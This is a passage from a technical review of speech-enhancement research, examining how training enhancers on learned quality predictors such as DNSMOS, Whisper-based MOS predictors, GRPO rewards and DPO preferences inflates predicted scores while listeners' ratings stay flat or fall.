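DNSMOS did fairly well on the four rows whose systems had not trained on it. Its OVRL scores differ from the listeners' ratings by 0.04 to 0.39 points, and it ranks the systems correctly except for a tie between the noisy speech and the RemixIT baseline. For Sheffield's entry, which did train on DNSMOS, the difference is 1.42 points. Four systems are too few to prove that DNSMOS is reliable on party recordings, but the pattern is what Goodhart's law predicts. The baseline, which has the second-largest difference, also had some exposure to DNSMOS, because the organizers used it to choose the baseline's final checkpoint.

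Could anyone have predicted the result without listeners? The intrusive metrics on the synthetic test set ranked the four enhancers in the same order as listeners did:

| System | SI-SDR | PESQ | STOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPU and ByteDance | 13.0 dB | 2.40 | 0.80 |
| ISDS1 | 12.4 dB | 1.95 | 0.73 |
| none (noisy speech) | 6.6 dB | 1.55 | 0.71 |
| RemixIT baseline | 10.1 dB | 1.69 | 0.68 |
| Sheffield, fine-tuned | 4.7 dB | 1.59 | 0.64 |

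Sheffield's entry scored below the noisy speech on SI-SDR and STOI, which were held-out metrics for it, and this was a good reason to doubt its DNSMOS score. These metrics were less reliable for judging whether an enhancer is better than no enhancement. SI-SDR is much higher for the RemixIT baseline than for the noisy speech, and PESQ is lowest for the noisy speech. STOI matches the listeners' order in all five rows, but it measures intelligibility, and five rows could easily agree by chance.

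### Clip by clip

Leglaive and colleagues also compared the metrics with listeners' ratings clip by clip, on 115 single-speaker samples. DNSMOS's BAK score correlated at 0.73 with the listeners' background ratings. No other non-intrusive metric had a correlation above 0.50 with its corresponding rating, whereas all three DNSMOS scores had correlations above 0.70 in Microsoft's own clip-level tests.

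The three DNSMOS scores correlated with one another about as strongly as the listeners' three ratings did. DNSMOS had evidently learned how ratings of speech, background and overall quality usually correlate, but this pattern holds for almost any set of recordings, so it is little evidence that a particular score is right.

Leglaive and colleagues conclude that DNSMOS generalizes poorly to party recordings. This probably explains part of its weak correlation with listeners' ratings, since multiple rooms, distant microphones and conversational speech differ from most of its training data. But one of the four enhancers was trained on DNSMOS, and its clips received very high DNSMOS scores and very low ratings, which must also lower the correlation. Recalculating the correlation without those clips would separate the two effects. Anyone can do this, because the organizers published the audio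 and every individual rating in *CHiME-7 UDASE evaluation data* (2024).

Neural predictors can fail on this material even when no system has been trained to maximize their scores. Leglaive and colleagues tested TorchAudio-Squim, a network that estimates SI-SDR, PESQ and STOI without a reference signal. Its developers had reported correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 with the real metrics, but on reverberant LibriCHiME-5 the correlations were between 0.20 and 0.30.

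### White noise and clean speech

To find out what DNSMOS rewards on this kind of material, Leglaive and colleagues scored two outputs that no enhancer had produced. One was white noise, a steady hiss with no speech in it, and the other was the clean reference speech itself, as a perfect enhancer would return it:

| Recording | SIG | BAK | OVRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| white noise | 2.86 | 1.08 | 2.22 |
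| noisy speech | 3.50 | 2.93 | 2.85 |
| clean speech | 3.41 | 3.67 | 2.91 |
| Sheffield, fine-tuned | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.53 |

The BAK score for white noise is close to the minimum, as it should be. But its SIG score of 2.86 is not far below the scores of real speech, which makes no sense for a recording without speech.

The result for clean speech matters more for training. A perfect enhancer would have raised OVRL by 0.06 points, while Sheffield's entry raised it by 0.68. With SIG as the target, a perfect enhancer would even have lowered the score. Suppose the program maps the DNSMOS range of 1 to 5 onto 0 to 1. A clean recording with a SIG of 3.41 then has a normalized score of about 0.60, and a perfectly accurate discriminator would give the generator a loss of

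$$(0.60-1)^2=0.16$$

This part of the loss is 0.14 for noisy speech with a SIG of 3.50 and 0.07 for Sheffield's output, which has a SIG of 3.96. On recordings like these, it pushes the enhancer away from clean speech, and only the other two parts of the loss counteract it.

Leglaive and colleagues partly excuse DNSMOS. The "clean" speech comes from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings by volunteers. Some of the recordings are poor, so listeners might not give them top ratings either. The clean speech also includes room echo, which UDASE systems were supposed to keep. Neither point explains why listeners would prefer Sheffield's output, and they did not prefer it on the party recordings.

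SIG was also an awkward target because no team had noticeably improved listeners' ratings of the speech in the challenge that supplied much of the training data for DNSMOS. Removing noise can leave speech as natural as it was, but seldom makes it more natural. A gain of 0.44 in predicted SIG on the party recordings was far larger than any gain listeners had reported for the systems used to train DNSMOS.

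Sheffield's experiments with other targets fit this explanation. With BAK as the target and the other losses in place, SI-SDR was 6.95 decibels before fine-tuning and 6.89 after it, both slightly above the value for the noisy speech. BAK also agreed best with listeners, though nobody has played them the BAK-trained versions. The team's next system, described in *Multi-CMGAN+/+* (Close, Ravenscroft and colleagues, 2023), was trained on several metrics at once. It again raised OVRL, while SI-SDR mostly fell below that of the noisy input.

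### Why the two entries fared differently

Both the best-rated and the worst-rated system used a MetricGAN discriminator, so its presence alone can't explain the result. The two systems were trained on different metrics, and PESQ has one clear advantage as a target. It compares the output with the clean speech, so returning the clean speech always earns the highest score, whereas with DNSMOS a different output can score highest. This advantage is limited, because the PESQetarian produced outputs that sounded awful but had a PESQ near the maximum.

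Zhang and colleagues' comparison suggests that the choice of metric mattered less than how much influence it had. When they replaced PESQ with DNSMOS in the same network, SI-SDR was only 0.17 decibels lower and still 2 decibels above that of the noisy speech. The DNSMOS discriminator apparently did little harm when combined with a loss dominated by the signal-to-noise ratio. They measured this on synthetic speech before adaptation, and they don't report which DNSMOS output they used, so it may not have been SIG.

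The teams also used different data. NPU and ByteDance adapted their network to the party recordings, while Sheffield trained only on synthetic mixtures, which included party noise only during fine-tuning. Adaptation did not guarantee success, since the RemixIT baseline was also adapted and was rated below the noisy speech. But even without its discriminator, Sheffield's network did not change SI-SDR from that of the noisy speech, which suggests that it was not a good enhancer for this material.

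The winner gained its lead over ISDS1 in the background ratings, where it scored 1.22 points higher. Listeners rated the speech of the two systems almost the same, at 3.41 and 3.43. Contrast stretching may account for some of the background difference, because it pushes noise that is already weak further below the speech. The PESQ discriminator, the extra noise data or the network itself could also be responsible. The listening test included only the complete system, so its results can't separate these effects.

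The same limitation applies to Sheffield's entry. Leglaive and colleagues attribute its low ratings to training on DNSMOS, and the fall in SI-SDR after the team added the discriminator supports this explanation. But listeners heard only the version with the discriminator. If they had also rated the same network trained and fine-tuned on the waveform and spectrogram losses alone, the difference in ratings would have shown how much of the damage came from DNSMOS and how much from the rest of the system.

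## Varying the weight of a quality predictor in the loss

The poor ratings of their CHiME-7 entry prompted three members of the Sheffield team, Close, Hain and Goetze (2024), to run a comparison of this kind a year later, with a different enhancer and predictor. In *Hallucination in Perceptual Metric-Driven Speech Enhancement Networks*, they trained the same enhancer eleven times and changed only how much of the loss came from a network that predicts listeners' ratings. At one extreme, the enhancer learned only from clean speech, and at the other only from the predictor.

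### A more accurate predictor

The predictor builds on Whisper, a speech recognizer trained on 680,000 hours of labelled speech. Whisper's encoder turns audio into features, which its decoder turns into words. Close and colleagues kept the encoder unchanged, dropped the decoder, and trained a smaller network to turn the features into a single score. Listeners had rated the training recordings from 1 to 5. Each rating was divided by 5, so a normalized score of 0.6 stands for a MOS of 3.

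They tested the predictor on three sets of rated speech from NISQA, a public dataset with its own predictor. The new predictor's rank correlation with listeners' ratings averaged 0.91, compared with 0.82 for NISQA's, and its typical error was 0.40 points instead of 0.51. In *WhiSQA*, Close, Hong and colleagues (2025) found that a later version's scores followed listeners' speech and overall ratings of the CHiME-7 recordings more closely than DNSMOS scores did.

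The researchers froze the predictor before training the enhancer, as Fu and colleagues had done with Quality-Net. Computing the true PESQ had revealed Quality-Net's errors, but this predictor estimates listeners' ratings, so checking it the same way requires ratings from listeners.

### The two parts of the loss

The loss is a weighted average of a spectral error and a predictor term:

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{spec}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{pred}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{pred}}=\left(1-P(\hat s)\right)^2$$

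$P(\hat s)$ is the predictor's normalized score for the enhanced recording. The spectral error compares the enhanced spectrogram $\hat S$ with the clean one, $S$, over $T$ frames and $F$ frequencies:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{spec}}=\frac{1}{TF}\sum_{t,f}\Big|\left(|S_r|-|\hat S_r|\right)+\left(|S_i|-|\hat S_i|\right)\Big|$$

The subscripts $r$ and $i$ stand for the real and imaginary parts of a cell. In this form, which may be a misprint, errors in the two parts can cancel. For example, a real part that is 0.2 too small and an imaginary part that is 0.2 too large give a total error of zero.

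As with DNSMOS on the CHiME-7 material, clean speech doesn't get the best score. The clean recordings of the VoiceBank-DEMAND test set average 0.67, or a MOS of 3.35, so the predictor term would be about $(1-0.67)^2=0.11$ even for a perfect enhancer.

The enhancer was DPT-FSNet, which multiplies the real and imaginary parts of each cell by separate mask values. This lets it change the phase as well as the magnitude, so it has more freedom than MetricGAN's generator. Each version trained for 200 passes through the VoiceBank-DEMAND training data.

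### From one extreme to the other

These are the test scores for five of the eleven weights:

| Training | PESQ | STOI | SI-SDR | DNSMOS OVRL | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (noisy speech) | 1.97 | 0.92 | 8.44 dB | 3.36 | 0.58 |
| α = 1 (spectral error only) | 2.99 | 0.95 | 19.82 dB | 3.86 | 0.65 |
| α = 0.9 | 2.93 | 0.94 | 19.70 dB | 3.95 | 0.68 |
| α = 0.5 | 2.65 | 0.93 | 19.43 dB | 3.84 | 0.77 |
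| α = 0.1 | 2.37 | 0.91 | 17.72 dB | 3.75 | 0.76 |
| α = 0 (predictor only) | 1.43 | 0.41 | −29.68 dB | 2.42 | 0.88 |

When trained on the predictor alone, the enhancer destroyed the speech. The error had more than 900 times as much energy as the speech, and Close and colleagues describe the output as seemingly meaningless content that doesn't resemble the input. The predictor gave this output a score of 0.88, which corresponds to a MOS of 4.4, a full point above clean speech. Sheffield's CHiME-7 network had failed in much the same way when trained on DNSMOS alone.

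The scores don't change evenly between the extremes. The predictor's score reaches 0.79 at α = 0.6 and then stays between 0.75 and 0.77 down to α = 0.1. PESQ loses 0.30 points between α = 0.9 and α = 0.8, then hardly changes until α = 0.2. The paper reports one model for each weight, so some differences between neighbouring weights may be due to chance.

The model trained with α = 0.9 had the highest DNSMOS score overall, even above the clean recordings at 3.88, although DNSMOS was not used in training. Close and colleagues found that some clean recordings contain breathing, which the enhancer removes, and this may explain part of the difference. They cautiously suggest that a small weight on the predictor might improve the sound.

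### A sound in the first half second

In the spectrograms of a test recording, the researchers noticed a distortion in the first half second. It grew more prominent with the weight on the predictor and was strongest in the version trained on the predictor alone. It was somewhat like speech and didn't resemble the noise in that part of the recording. It looked and sounded the same in all the audio from these enhancers. The researchers call it a hallucination because nothing in the input corresponds to it.

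Their explanation is that the predictor happened to learn from rated recordings to give high scores to audio that contains a sound like this one, and the enhancer then learned to add the sound because doing so lowered the loss. The sound appears at the start because recordings in VoiceBank-DEMAND often begin with a short stretch without speech.

The evidence fits this account. All the enhancers trained against the same frozen predictor, which would explain why they produce the same sound, and a larger weight on the predictor made the sound stronger. But the paper doesn't test whether the sound itself raises the score. The simplest test would be to add the sound to clean recordings, remove it from enhanced ones, and score both again. The PESQetarian paper reports a test like this, in which its click was added to noisy files.

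Even a positive result would show only that the predictor overrates the sound, not why. To find out why, someone would have to remove similar sounds with high ratings from the predictor's training data, retrain the predictor and see whether new enhancers still produce the sound. The sound's position needs a separate test, because the silence at the start isn't the only possible reason for it. Whisper pads every recording to 30 seconds and adds a code for each moment's position, so the predictor might score the same sound differently at the beginning than later. Adding a second of silence to the start of the training files would show whether the sound moves.

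The predictor's accuracy did not indicate any of this. *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?* found more generally that accuracy doesn't indicate how easy a predictor is to exploit. In that paper, tuning an enhancer on one predictor without a reference loss raised the predicted quality by 0.26 points but lowered PESQ by 0.23 points and SI-SDR by 6.1 decibels.

### What sixteen listeners heard

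Sixteen people gave P.835 ratings to 15 files, three for each condition, so every average below comes from 48 ratings:

| Training | Speech | Background | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (noisy speech) | 4.54 | 2.92 | 3.67 |
| α = 1 | 4.50 | 4.67 | 4.42 |
| α = 0.9 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 4.25 |
| α = 0.5 | 4.06 | 3.58 | 3.63 |
| α = 0.1 | 4.35 | 3.83 | 3.94 |

The paper is inconsistent about which versions the listeners heard. Its text lists α = 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but its results table has a row for α = 1 and none for α = 0. The table is almost certainly right, because listeners would not have given the best overall rating to an enhancer that destroyed the speech. So the version trained on the predictor alone has no ratings.

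Listeners liked the version without the predictor best. With equal weights on the two terms, the overall rating was 0.79 points lower, about the same as for the unprocessed recordings, even though the enhancer still removed the noise. The background rating fell by 1.09 points and the speech rating by 0.44. Close and colleagues conclude that listeners could hear the sound the enhancer had added and counted it as part of the background.

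The ratings don't fall steadily, however. The version with α = 0.1 did better than the one with α = 0.5 on all three scales, although the predictor had far more influence on it. The paper calls this difference significant but reports no statistical test. If the ratings are independent, the standard deviations in the table imply a standard error of about 0.18 for the overall difference of 0.31 points, so the difference falls short of the usual threshold for significance. The gap between α = 1 and α = 0.9 is even less certain. Each condition also had only three files, so a single file in which the sound was unusually loud could reverse the order of two versions. In the larger test by de Oliveira and colleagues, listeners' preference fell with each increase in the weight on PESQ.

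The drop from α = 1 to α = 0.5 is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance variation in the ratings, but it is based on only six files.

### What a little reference loss prevents

At α = 0.1 the spectral error has only a tenth of the weight, yet the speech survived. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose this enhancer changed its output to the kind that the predictor-only version produces. Its predictor score would rise from 0.76 to 0.88, and the weighted predictor term would fall by

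$$0.9\times\left[(1-0.76)^2-(1-0.88)^2\right]\approx 0.039$$

This change lowers the total loss only if the weighted spectral error rises by less than 0.039, or an average of less than 0.39 per cell. Replacing the speech with unrelated sound changes nearly every cell that contains speech, so it probably raises the error by more than that. The predictor term can never offset a large spectral error, because its value always lies between 0 and 1.

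A short sound adds much less to the loss, since the spectral error is averaged over the whole recording. If a recording lasts three seconds and the added sound fills a quarter of the frequencies for half a second, the sound occupies one cell in 24. An error of 0.5 in each of these cells raises the average by only 0.02. With equal weights, adding the sound lowers the total loss if it raises the predictor's score from 0.65 to a little over 0.68, and the actual score at α = 0.5 was 0.77. These values for the sound are invented, but they illustrate how a reference loss can protect the speech and still allow an audible artifact.

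For the same reason, the sound barely affects SI-SDR, which was only 0.4 decibels lower at α = 0.5 than at α = 1. The overall DNSMOS fell by just 0.02 points. Neither drop is large enough to indicate the poor background ratings. PESQ fell by 0.34 points, a clearer sign of the problem, but it was lower at α = 0.1 than at α = 0.5, while listeners rated α = 0.1 higher.

### Other ways to combine a predictor with a reference

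*Attention-based Speech Enhancement Using Human Quality Perception Modelling* (2023) had earlier compared using a MOS predictor as the only loss with combining it with signal losses. The combined losses gave the highest predicted MOS, and somewhat higher PESQ than the predictor alone. However, the enhancers were trained to raise predicted MOS, so it is hardly a held-out metric.

A more recent experiment included listeners. Ochiai, Delcroix and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Predicted MOS Scores, Not Perceived Quality*, took finished recordings from seven systems in the URGENT 2026 challenge and adjusted the audio itself, without training a network. For each enhanced recording $\hat s$, they looked for an added signal $z$ that minimizes

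$$(1-\lambda)\,d(\hat s+z,\hat s)-\frac{\lambda}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}P_m(\hat s+z)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the audio has moved from the original enhanced version, and $P_1$ to $P_4$ are four MOS predictors. They expected that a signal would be more likely to sound better if it raised four different predictors at once. These are the changes for one of the systems at two weights:

| Score | λ = 0.005 | λ = 0.05 |
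|---|---|---|
| DNSMOS | +0.49 | +0.71 |
| NISQA | +1.31 | +1.99 |
| UTMOS | +0.14 | +0.49 |
| SCOREQ | +0.14 | +0.30 |
| DistillMOS (not optimized) | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| PESQ (not optimized) | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| Listeners, 0 to 100 | −0.22 | −1.20 |

The scores from all four predictors rose, and rose further with the larger weight, but neither change in the eleven listeners' ratings is statistically significant. At the smaller weight, Ochiai and colleagues could rule out a real change of more than 1.8 points in either direction. The same listeners rated two of the original systems 8.48 points apart, so the test could detect a difference of ordinary size. Here the distance term prevented clear harm, but the sound didn't improve with the scores.

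*Improving Speech Enhancement with Multi-Metric Supervision from Learned Quality Assessment* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained an enhancer on real noisy recordings using a frozen network that predicts 22 metrics at once. The enhancer learned to produce audio that scored well without sounding better. To counter this, the paper added a penalty like the one in MetricGAN-U, but for moving away from what the enhancer produced before this training. Such a penalty also holds back real improvements, because it applies to any change from the earlier output.

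For synthetic recordings, where the clean speech is available, Wang and colleagues also feed the predictor both the enhanced and the clean recording and minimize the difference between its internal features for the two. Clean speech then has a loss of zero, and adding invented sounds can't bring the loss any lower, whatever score the predictor would give them.

*Effect of noise suppression losses on speech distortion and ASR performance* (2021) divides each recording's spectral error by its predicted MOS, which removes the need to choose a weight. A recording with a predicted MOS of 2 counts twice as much as one with the same spectral error and a predicted MOS of 4. The enhancer can still lower its loss by inflating the predicted MOS, but on a scale from 1 to 5 this reduces the loss by a factor of five at most, and the reduction approaches zero as the spectral error does. Like the feature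 comparison, this method works only with synthetic recordings.

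## DNSMOS as a reward in reinforcement learning

A generative enhancer includes a random draw, so unlike an ordinary enhancer, it can produce several different clean versions of the same noisy recording. Since 2025, researchers have used this to tune already trained generative enhancers. They score several versions with DNSMOS or a similar metric and train the enhancer to make the higher-scoring ones more probable, much as Koizumi's team did with PESQ in 2017 and 2018. This training uses the metric itself, so it avoids surrogate error but not metric error.

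### One group of four

The simplest case is an enhancer that works like a text-generating language model. A neural codec represents speech as a sequence of tokens, each from a fixed list of short sounds. The enhancer computes a probability for every possible next token and samples one. The codec turns the finished sequence back into audio. Multiplying the probabilities of the sampled tokens gives the probability of the whole output, which training can raise or lower.

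Suppose the program draws four enhanced versions of the café recording, and their overall DNSMOS scores are 3.10, 3.25, 3.30 and 3.55. The mean $\mu$ is 3.30 and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.162. As in Koizumi's method, the program subtracts the mean from each score, but it then also divides by the standard deviation. The result is the version's advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

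The four advantages are −1.23, −0.31, 0 and +1.54. Training makes the fourth version more probable and the first two less probable, and the third has no effect.

Because of the division by the standard deviation, scores only a tenth as far apart (3.280, 3.295, 3.300 and 3.325) would give exactly the same advantages. Listeners could hardly confirm differences that small, and DNSMOS is only moderately accurate on single clips, so such a group probably trains the enhancer mostly on the metric's errors.

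This method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which comes from the training of large language models. In the variant GSPO (group sequence policy optimization), the program maximizes

$$\mathbb E\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

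Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of output $y$ for the noisy recording $x$ under the current model, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the same probability under the model that produced the four versions. With $\epsilon=0.2$, raising the fourth version's probability by more than 20 percent does not increase the objective any further. GRPO computes the ratio $\rho$ for every token, and GSPO computes it once for the whole output.

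The last term is a penalty for leaving the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It averages $\ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the tuned model's outputs. An output that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start contributes $\ln 10\approx 2.3$, and one that the starting model would almost never produce contributes far more. If the program maximizes the plain reward minus this penalty, the best possible model has a known form:

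$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R/\beta}$$

If two versions are equally probable at the start and differ by 0.25 in DNSMOS, the higher-scoring one ends up 2.7 times as probable as the other with $\beta=0.25$, and about 150 times as probable with $\beta=0.05$. The penalty therefore discourages sounds that the starting model never produces, like the PESQetarian's click, but gives much less protection against an artifact that it already produces occasionally. If DNSMOS overrates that artifact, training can make it common.

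### FlowSE-GRPO

A team at Alibaba, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSE-GRPO*, applied GRPO to an enhancer that uses flow matching instead of tokens. Such an enhancer starts with a spectrogram of pure random noise, $x_0$, and moves it towards clean speech, $x_1$, in about ten steps. At time $t$, between 0 and 1, a training example lies on the straight line between the two:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$$

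The network takes $x_t$ and the noisy spectrogram and predicts the velocity, $v=x_1-x_0$. Each step adds $v\,\Delta t$ to $x_t$, and another network converts the final spectrogram into a waveform.

After the initial draw, nothing in this process is random, so the individual steps have no probabilities for GRPO to adjust. Wang and colleagues borrowed a solution from image generation, which adds fresh noise $\eta$ at each step:

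$$x_{t+\Delta t}=x_t+\left[v+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2(1-t)}\left(t\,v-x_t\right)\right]\Delta t+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\eta$$

The extra term in the brackets compensates for the noise, so the finished outputs have the same distribution as before. Each step is now a draw from a bell curve with a known centre and width, so its probability is easy to compute. The team added noise to only two early steps, which made the reward rise faster than training on all the steps did. After tuning, the enhancer goes back to steps without noise.

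In each round, the program produced ten versions of each of 72 noisy recordings, scored all 720 and updated the model four times. The final run had 5,000 updates, so it scored about 900,000 outputs.

The reward combines three scores, each divided by its standard deviation $s$ so that their scales match:

$$R=0.6\,\frac{R_{\text{DNSMOS}}}{s_{\text{DNSMOS}}}+\frac{R_{\text{speaker}}}{s_{\text{speaker}}}+\frac{R_{\text{SBS}}}{s_{\text{SBS}}}$$

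The DNSMOS term uses the overall rating. Speaker similarity measures whether the voice still resembles the one in the clean recording. SpeechBERTScore (SBS) compares the output with the clean recording using features from a pretrained speech network, and it drops if the content changes. Speaker similarity and SBS cover what DNSMOS can't measure, but they need clean references, so this training can't use real noisy recordings, which don't have them.

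Wang and colleagues first tried each reward alone. Training on DNSMOS alone raised it from about 3.36 to 3.59 within 1,500 updates. They call this increase implausible and describe it as reward hacking, which means raising a reward without improving what it is meant to measure. Training on speaker similarity or SpeechBERTScore alone raised the score used as the reward but lowered DNSMOS.

With the combined reward, all three scores rose on the test set of the 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge:

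| Test recordings | DNSMOS OVRL | Speaker similarity | SpeechBERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| without reverberation | 3.37 to 3.55 | 88.9 to 90.4 | 86.4 to 86.7 |
| with reverberation | 3.25 to 3.53 | 73.7 to 77.8 | 73.6 to 75.9 |
| real | 3.12 to 3.36 | | |

Every score in this table was part of the reward. Wang and colleagues report no held-out metric or listening test, so it is unknown whether the speech sounds better. When DNSMOS was the only reward, it rose by an amount they found implausible, and the combined reward still produced about three quarters of that increase. The other two terms may have made the remaining increase genuine, or they may only have kept the enhancer from damaging the voice and the words while it exploited DNSMOS in some other way.

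### Listeners compare the rewards

Five months later, researchers at ETH Zürich asked listeners to compare different rewards. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards*, tuned two token-based enhancers, UniSE and GenSE, with GSPO. For each noisy clip of five seconds, the program drew four versions and scored them with

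$$R=\text{DNSMOS}+(1-\text{WER})+\text{UTMOS}$$

WER, the word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a speech recognizer's transcript (here, the recognizer was Whisper), divided by the number of words spoken. UTMOS is another network that predicts MOS without a reference. The three terms have equal weights but different scales. DNSMOS and UTMOS run from 1 to 5, while $1-\text{WER}$ is usually between 0 and 1, so getting one more word right in a ten-word clip raises the reward as much as a 0.1-point gain in DNSMOS.

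On real recordings, overall DNSMOS rose from 3.26 to 3.37 for the UniSE enhancer and from 2.60 to 3.22 for GenSE. On the second benchmark, GenSE gained more than a point in personalized DNSMOS, a variant of the same metric. Berdoz and colleagues take this as evidence that the gains carry over to metrics outside the reward, but the two versions of DNSMOS probably share many errors. Their benchmark tables don't include WER, UTMOS or any other metric unrelated to DNSMOS.

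The listening test covered UniSE in five versions, one untuned and four tuned on different rewards. Twenty-one people wearing wired headphones each judged ten randomly chosen samples. For each sample, they heard the degraded recording and two enhanced versions of it, and had to pick one of the two. The last column gives Elo ratings, which summarize all the comparisons on one scale, as in chess:

| Reward | Wins against the untuned model | Wins against the composite | Elo |
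|---|---|---|---|
| composite | 71.4% | | 1571 |
| WER alone | 40.0% | 47.5% | 1541 |
| UTMOS alone | 51.7% | 42.9% | 1494 |
| none (untuned) | | 28.6% | 1476 |
| DNSMOS alone | 33.3% | 0% | 1335 |

Listeners preferred the model tuned with the composite reward to those tuned with any single reward, though its lead over the model tuned with WER alone was tiny. The model tuned with DNSMOS alone came last, below the untuned model. This fits the CHiME-7 result, and this test has the advantage of including the untuned version of the same network.

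These results are uncertain, however. Twenty-one people made ten choices each, which gives an average of 21 comparisons for each of the ten possible pairs. If the composite was compared with the untuned model 21 times, it won 15, and two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time. Berdoz and colleagues report no confidence intervals. Some results also contradict each other. The WER version lost to the untuned model but has a higher Elo rating, and the DNSMOS version lost every comparison with the composite but won half of those with the WER version, which was almost as good as the composite. The text and the table also differ on two of the comparisons with the untuned model, for which the text gives 37 percent for DNSMOS alone and 55 percent for UTMOS alone.

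They suggest that UTMOS was harder to exploit because its developers trained it on human ratings. This can't be the whole explanation, since Reddy and colleagues trained DNSMOS on human ratings too.

### Word error rate as a safeguard

A WER term is supposed to stop an enhancer from trading words for a cleaner sound. It can do this only if the recognizer loses words where people do. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) tested this with 20 people who typed out what they heard in noisy, clean and enhanced recordings. The recordings averaged 11 seconds, and listeners could replay them. The table gives the percentage of words transcribed correctly, next to the MOS predicted by SCOREQ:

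| Recording | Listeners | Whisper Large v3 Turbo | SCOREQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 95.1 | 98.1 | 4.59 |
| noisy | 85.6 | 94.1 | 1.91 |
| NCSN++M, trained on squared error | 81.2 | 91.4 | 2.80 |
| SEMamba | 77.7 | 86.7 | 3.07 |
| StoRM | 76.7 | 85.8 | 3.17 |
| Schrödinger bridge with PESQ in the loss | 76.1 | 84.7 | 3.04 |
| SGMSE+ | 69.0 | 77.9 | 3.46 |

All five enhancers made the speech harder to understand. SGMSE+ had the highest predicted quality of the five but the lowest word accuracy, so a reward based only on quality predictors could easily favor speech that people understand less well.

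Ranking the seven conditions by Whisper's word error rate (WER) gives the same order as the listeners' ranking, which supports using WER as a safeguard. But the choice of recognizer matters. QuartzNet, a much smaller one, had a lower WER on the output of all five enhancers than on the noisy speech, which would suggest that they all helped.

Whisper is also better than people at inferring words from context. Listeners missed 19 percent of the words in the output of NCSN++M, while Whisper missed 9 percent. The WER term therefore doesn't penalize an enhancer for damaging a word that people can no longer make out but Whisper can still infer. This safeguard has also been tested only on enhancers that weren't trained on WER. An enhancer tuned on Whisper's transcripts may learn to produce speech that works better for Whisper than for people. Something similar may have happened in speech synthesis.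 *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025) describes a synthesizer that spoke more slowly and clearly but less naturally after reinforcement learning.

Whisper sometimes gets stuck and repeats a phrase over and over. Added words count as errors, so WER has no upper limit, and the worst transcript in the study by de Oliveira and colleagues had a value of $1-\text{WER}$ of −20.6. The reward formula of Berdoz and colleagues sets no lower limit on this term. Suppose three versions of a clip have total rewards of 8.1, 8.3 and 8.5, and a fourth, with a DNSMOS of 3.4 and a UTMOS of 4.0, gets such a transcript. Its total is −13.2, and the four advantages are

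$$+0.56,\quad +0.58,\quad +0.60,\quad -1.73$$

The first three versions now count as almost equally good, and training makes all of them more probable, including the one that scored 8.1. Without the outlier in the group, training would have made that version less probable. When computing averages, de Oliveira and colleagues set negative values of $1-\text{WER}$ to zero to keep such outliers from distorting the results, and the same limit would work in a reward.

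### Learning from pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only pairs of outputs in which one is better than the other. Its loss follows from the formula for the best possible model, which can be solved for the reward:

$$R(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{a term that depends only on }x$$

In a comparison of two outputs for the same recording, the last term cancels. Inserting the rest into the Bradley–Terry model, with $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser, gives

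$$\mathcal L=-\ln\,\text{sigmoid}\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The loss is 0.693 at the start, when both ratios are 1. If the winner becomes 1.5 times as probable and the loser half as probable, the loss falls to 0.64 with $\beta=0.1$. The score only determines which version is the winner, so a win by 0.01 points counts as much as a win by a full point.

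Li, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Generative Speech Enhancement with Perceptual Feedback*, were the first to use DPO for speech enhancement, by their own account. They drew 32 versions of each training recording from their own retrained copy of GenSE, scored them with UTMOS and used the top four as winners and the bottom four as losers. Tuning took only 400 updates. They also kept GenSE's original loss, which ties the output to the clean speech:

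| Test set and training | UTMOS (trained) | NISQA | DNSMOS OVRL | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no reverberation, untuned | 3.91 | 3.92 | 3.41 | 0.691 |
| no reverberation, DPO | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.44 | 0.651 |
| no reverberation, DPO and original loss | 4.17 | 4.02 | 3.44 | 0.667 |
| reverberation, untuned | 2.03 | 2.51 | 3.16 | 0.445 |
| reverberation, DPO | 3.18 | 2.98 | 3.37 | 0.454 |
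| reverberation, DPO and original loss | 2.86 | 2.82 | 3.32 | 0.477 |

NISQA and DNSMOS, held out as metrics, both rose, though less than UTMOS. Without reverberation, the voice became less like the original talker's, but the original loss reduced this drift.

Twenty volunteers then compared the enhancer's output before and after tuning with both losses, on 30 recordings without reverberation. They chose the tuned version 378 times and the untuned one 222 times, and the tuned version won on 23 of the 30 recordings. Even if each recording counts as a single vote, two equally good systems would produce a split this uneven only about once in 200 tests. Tuning on a single predictor can therefore produce speech that listeners prefer, at least when the tuning is brief and the enhancer keeps its original loss.

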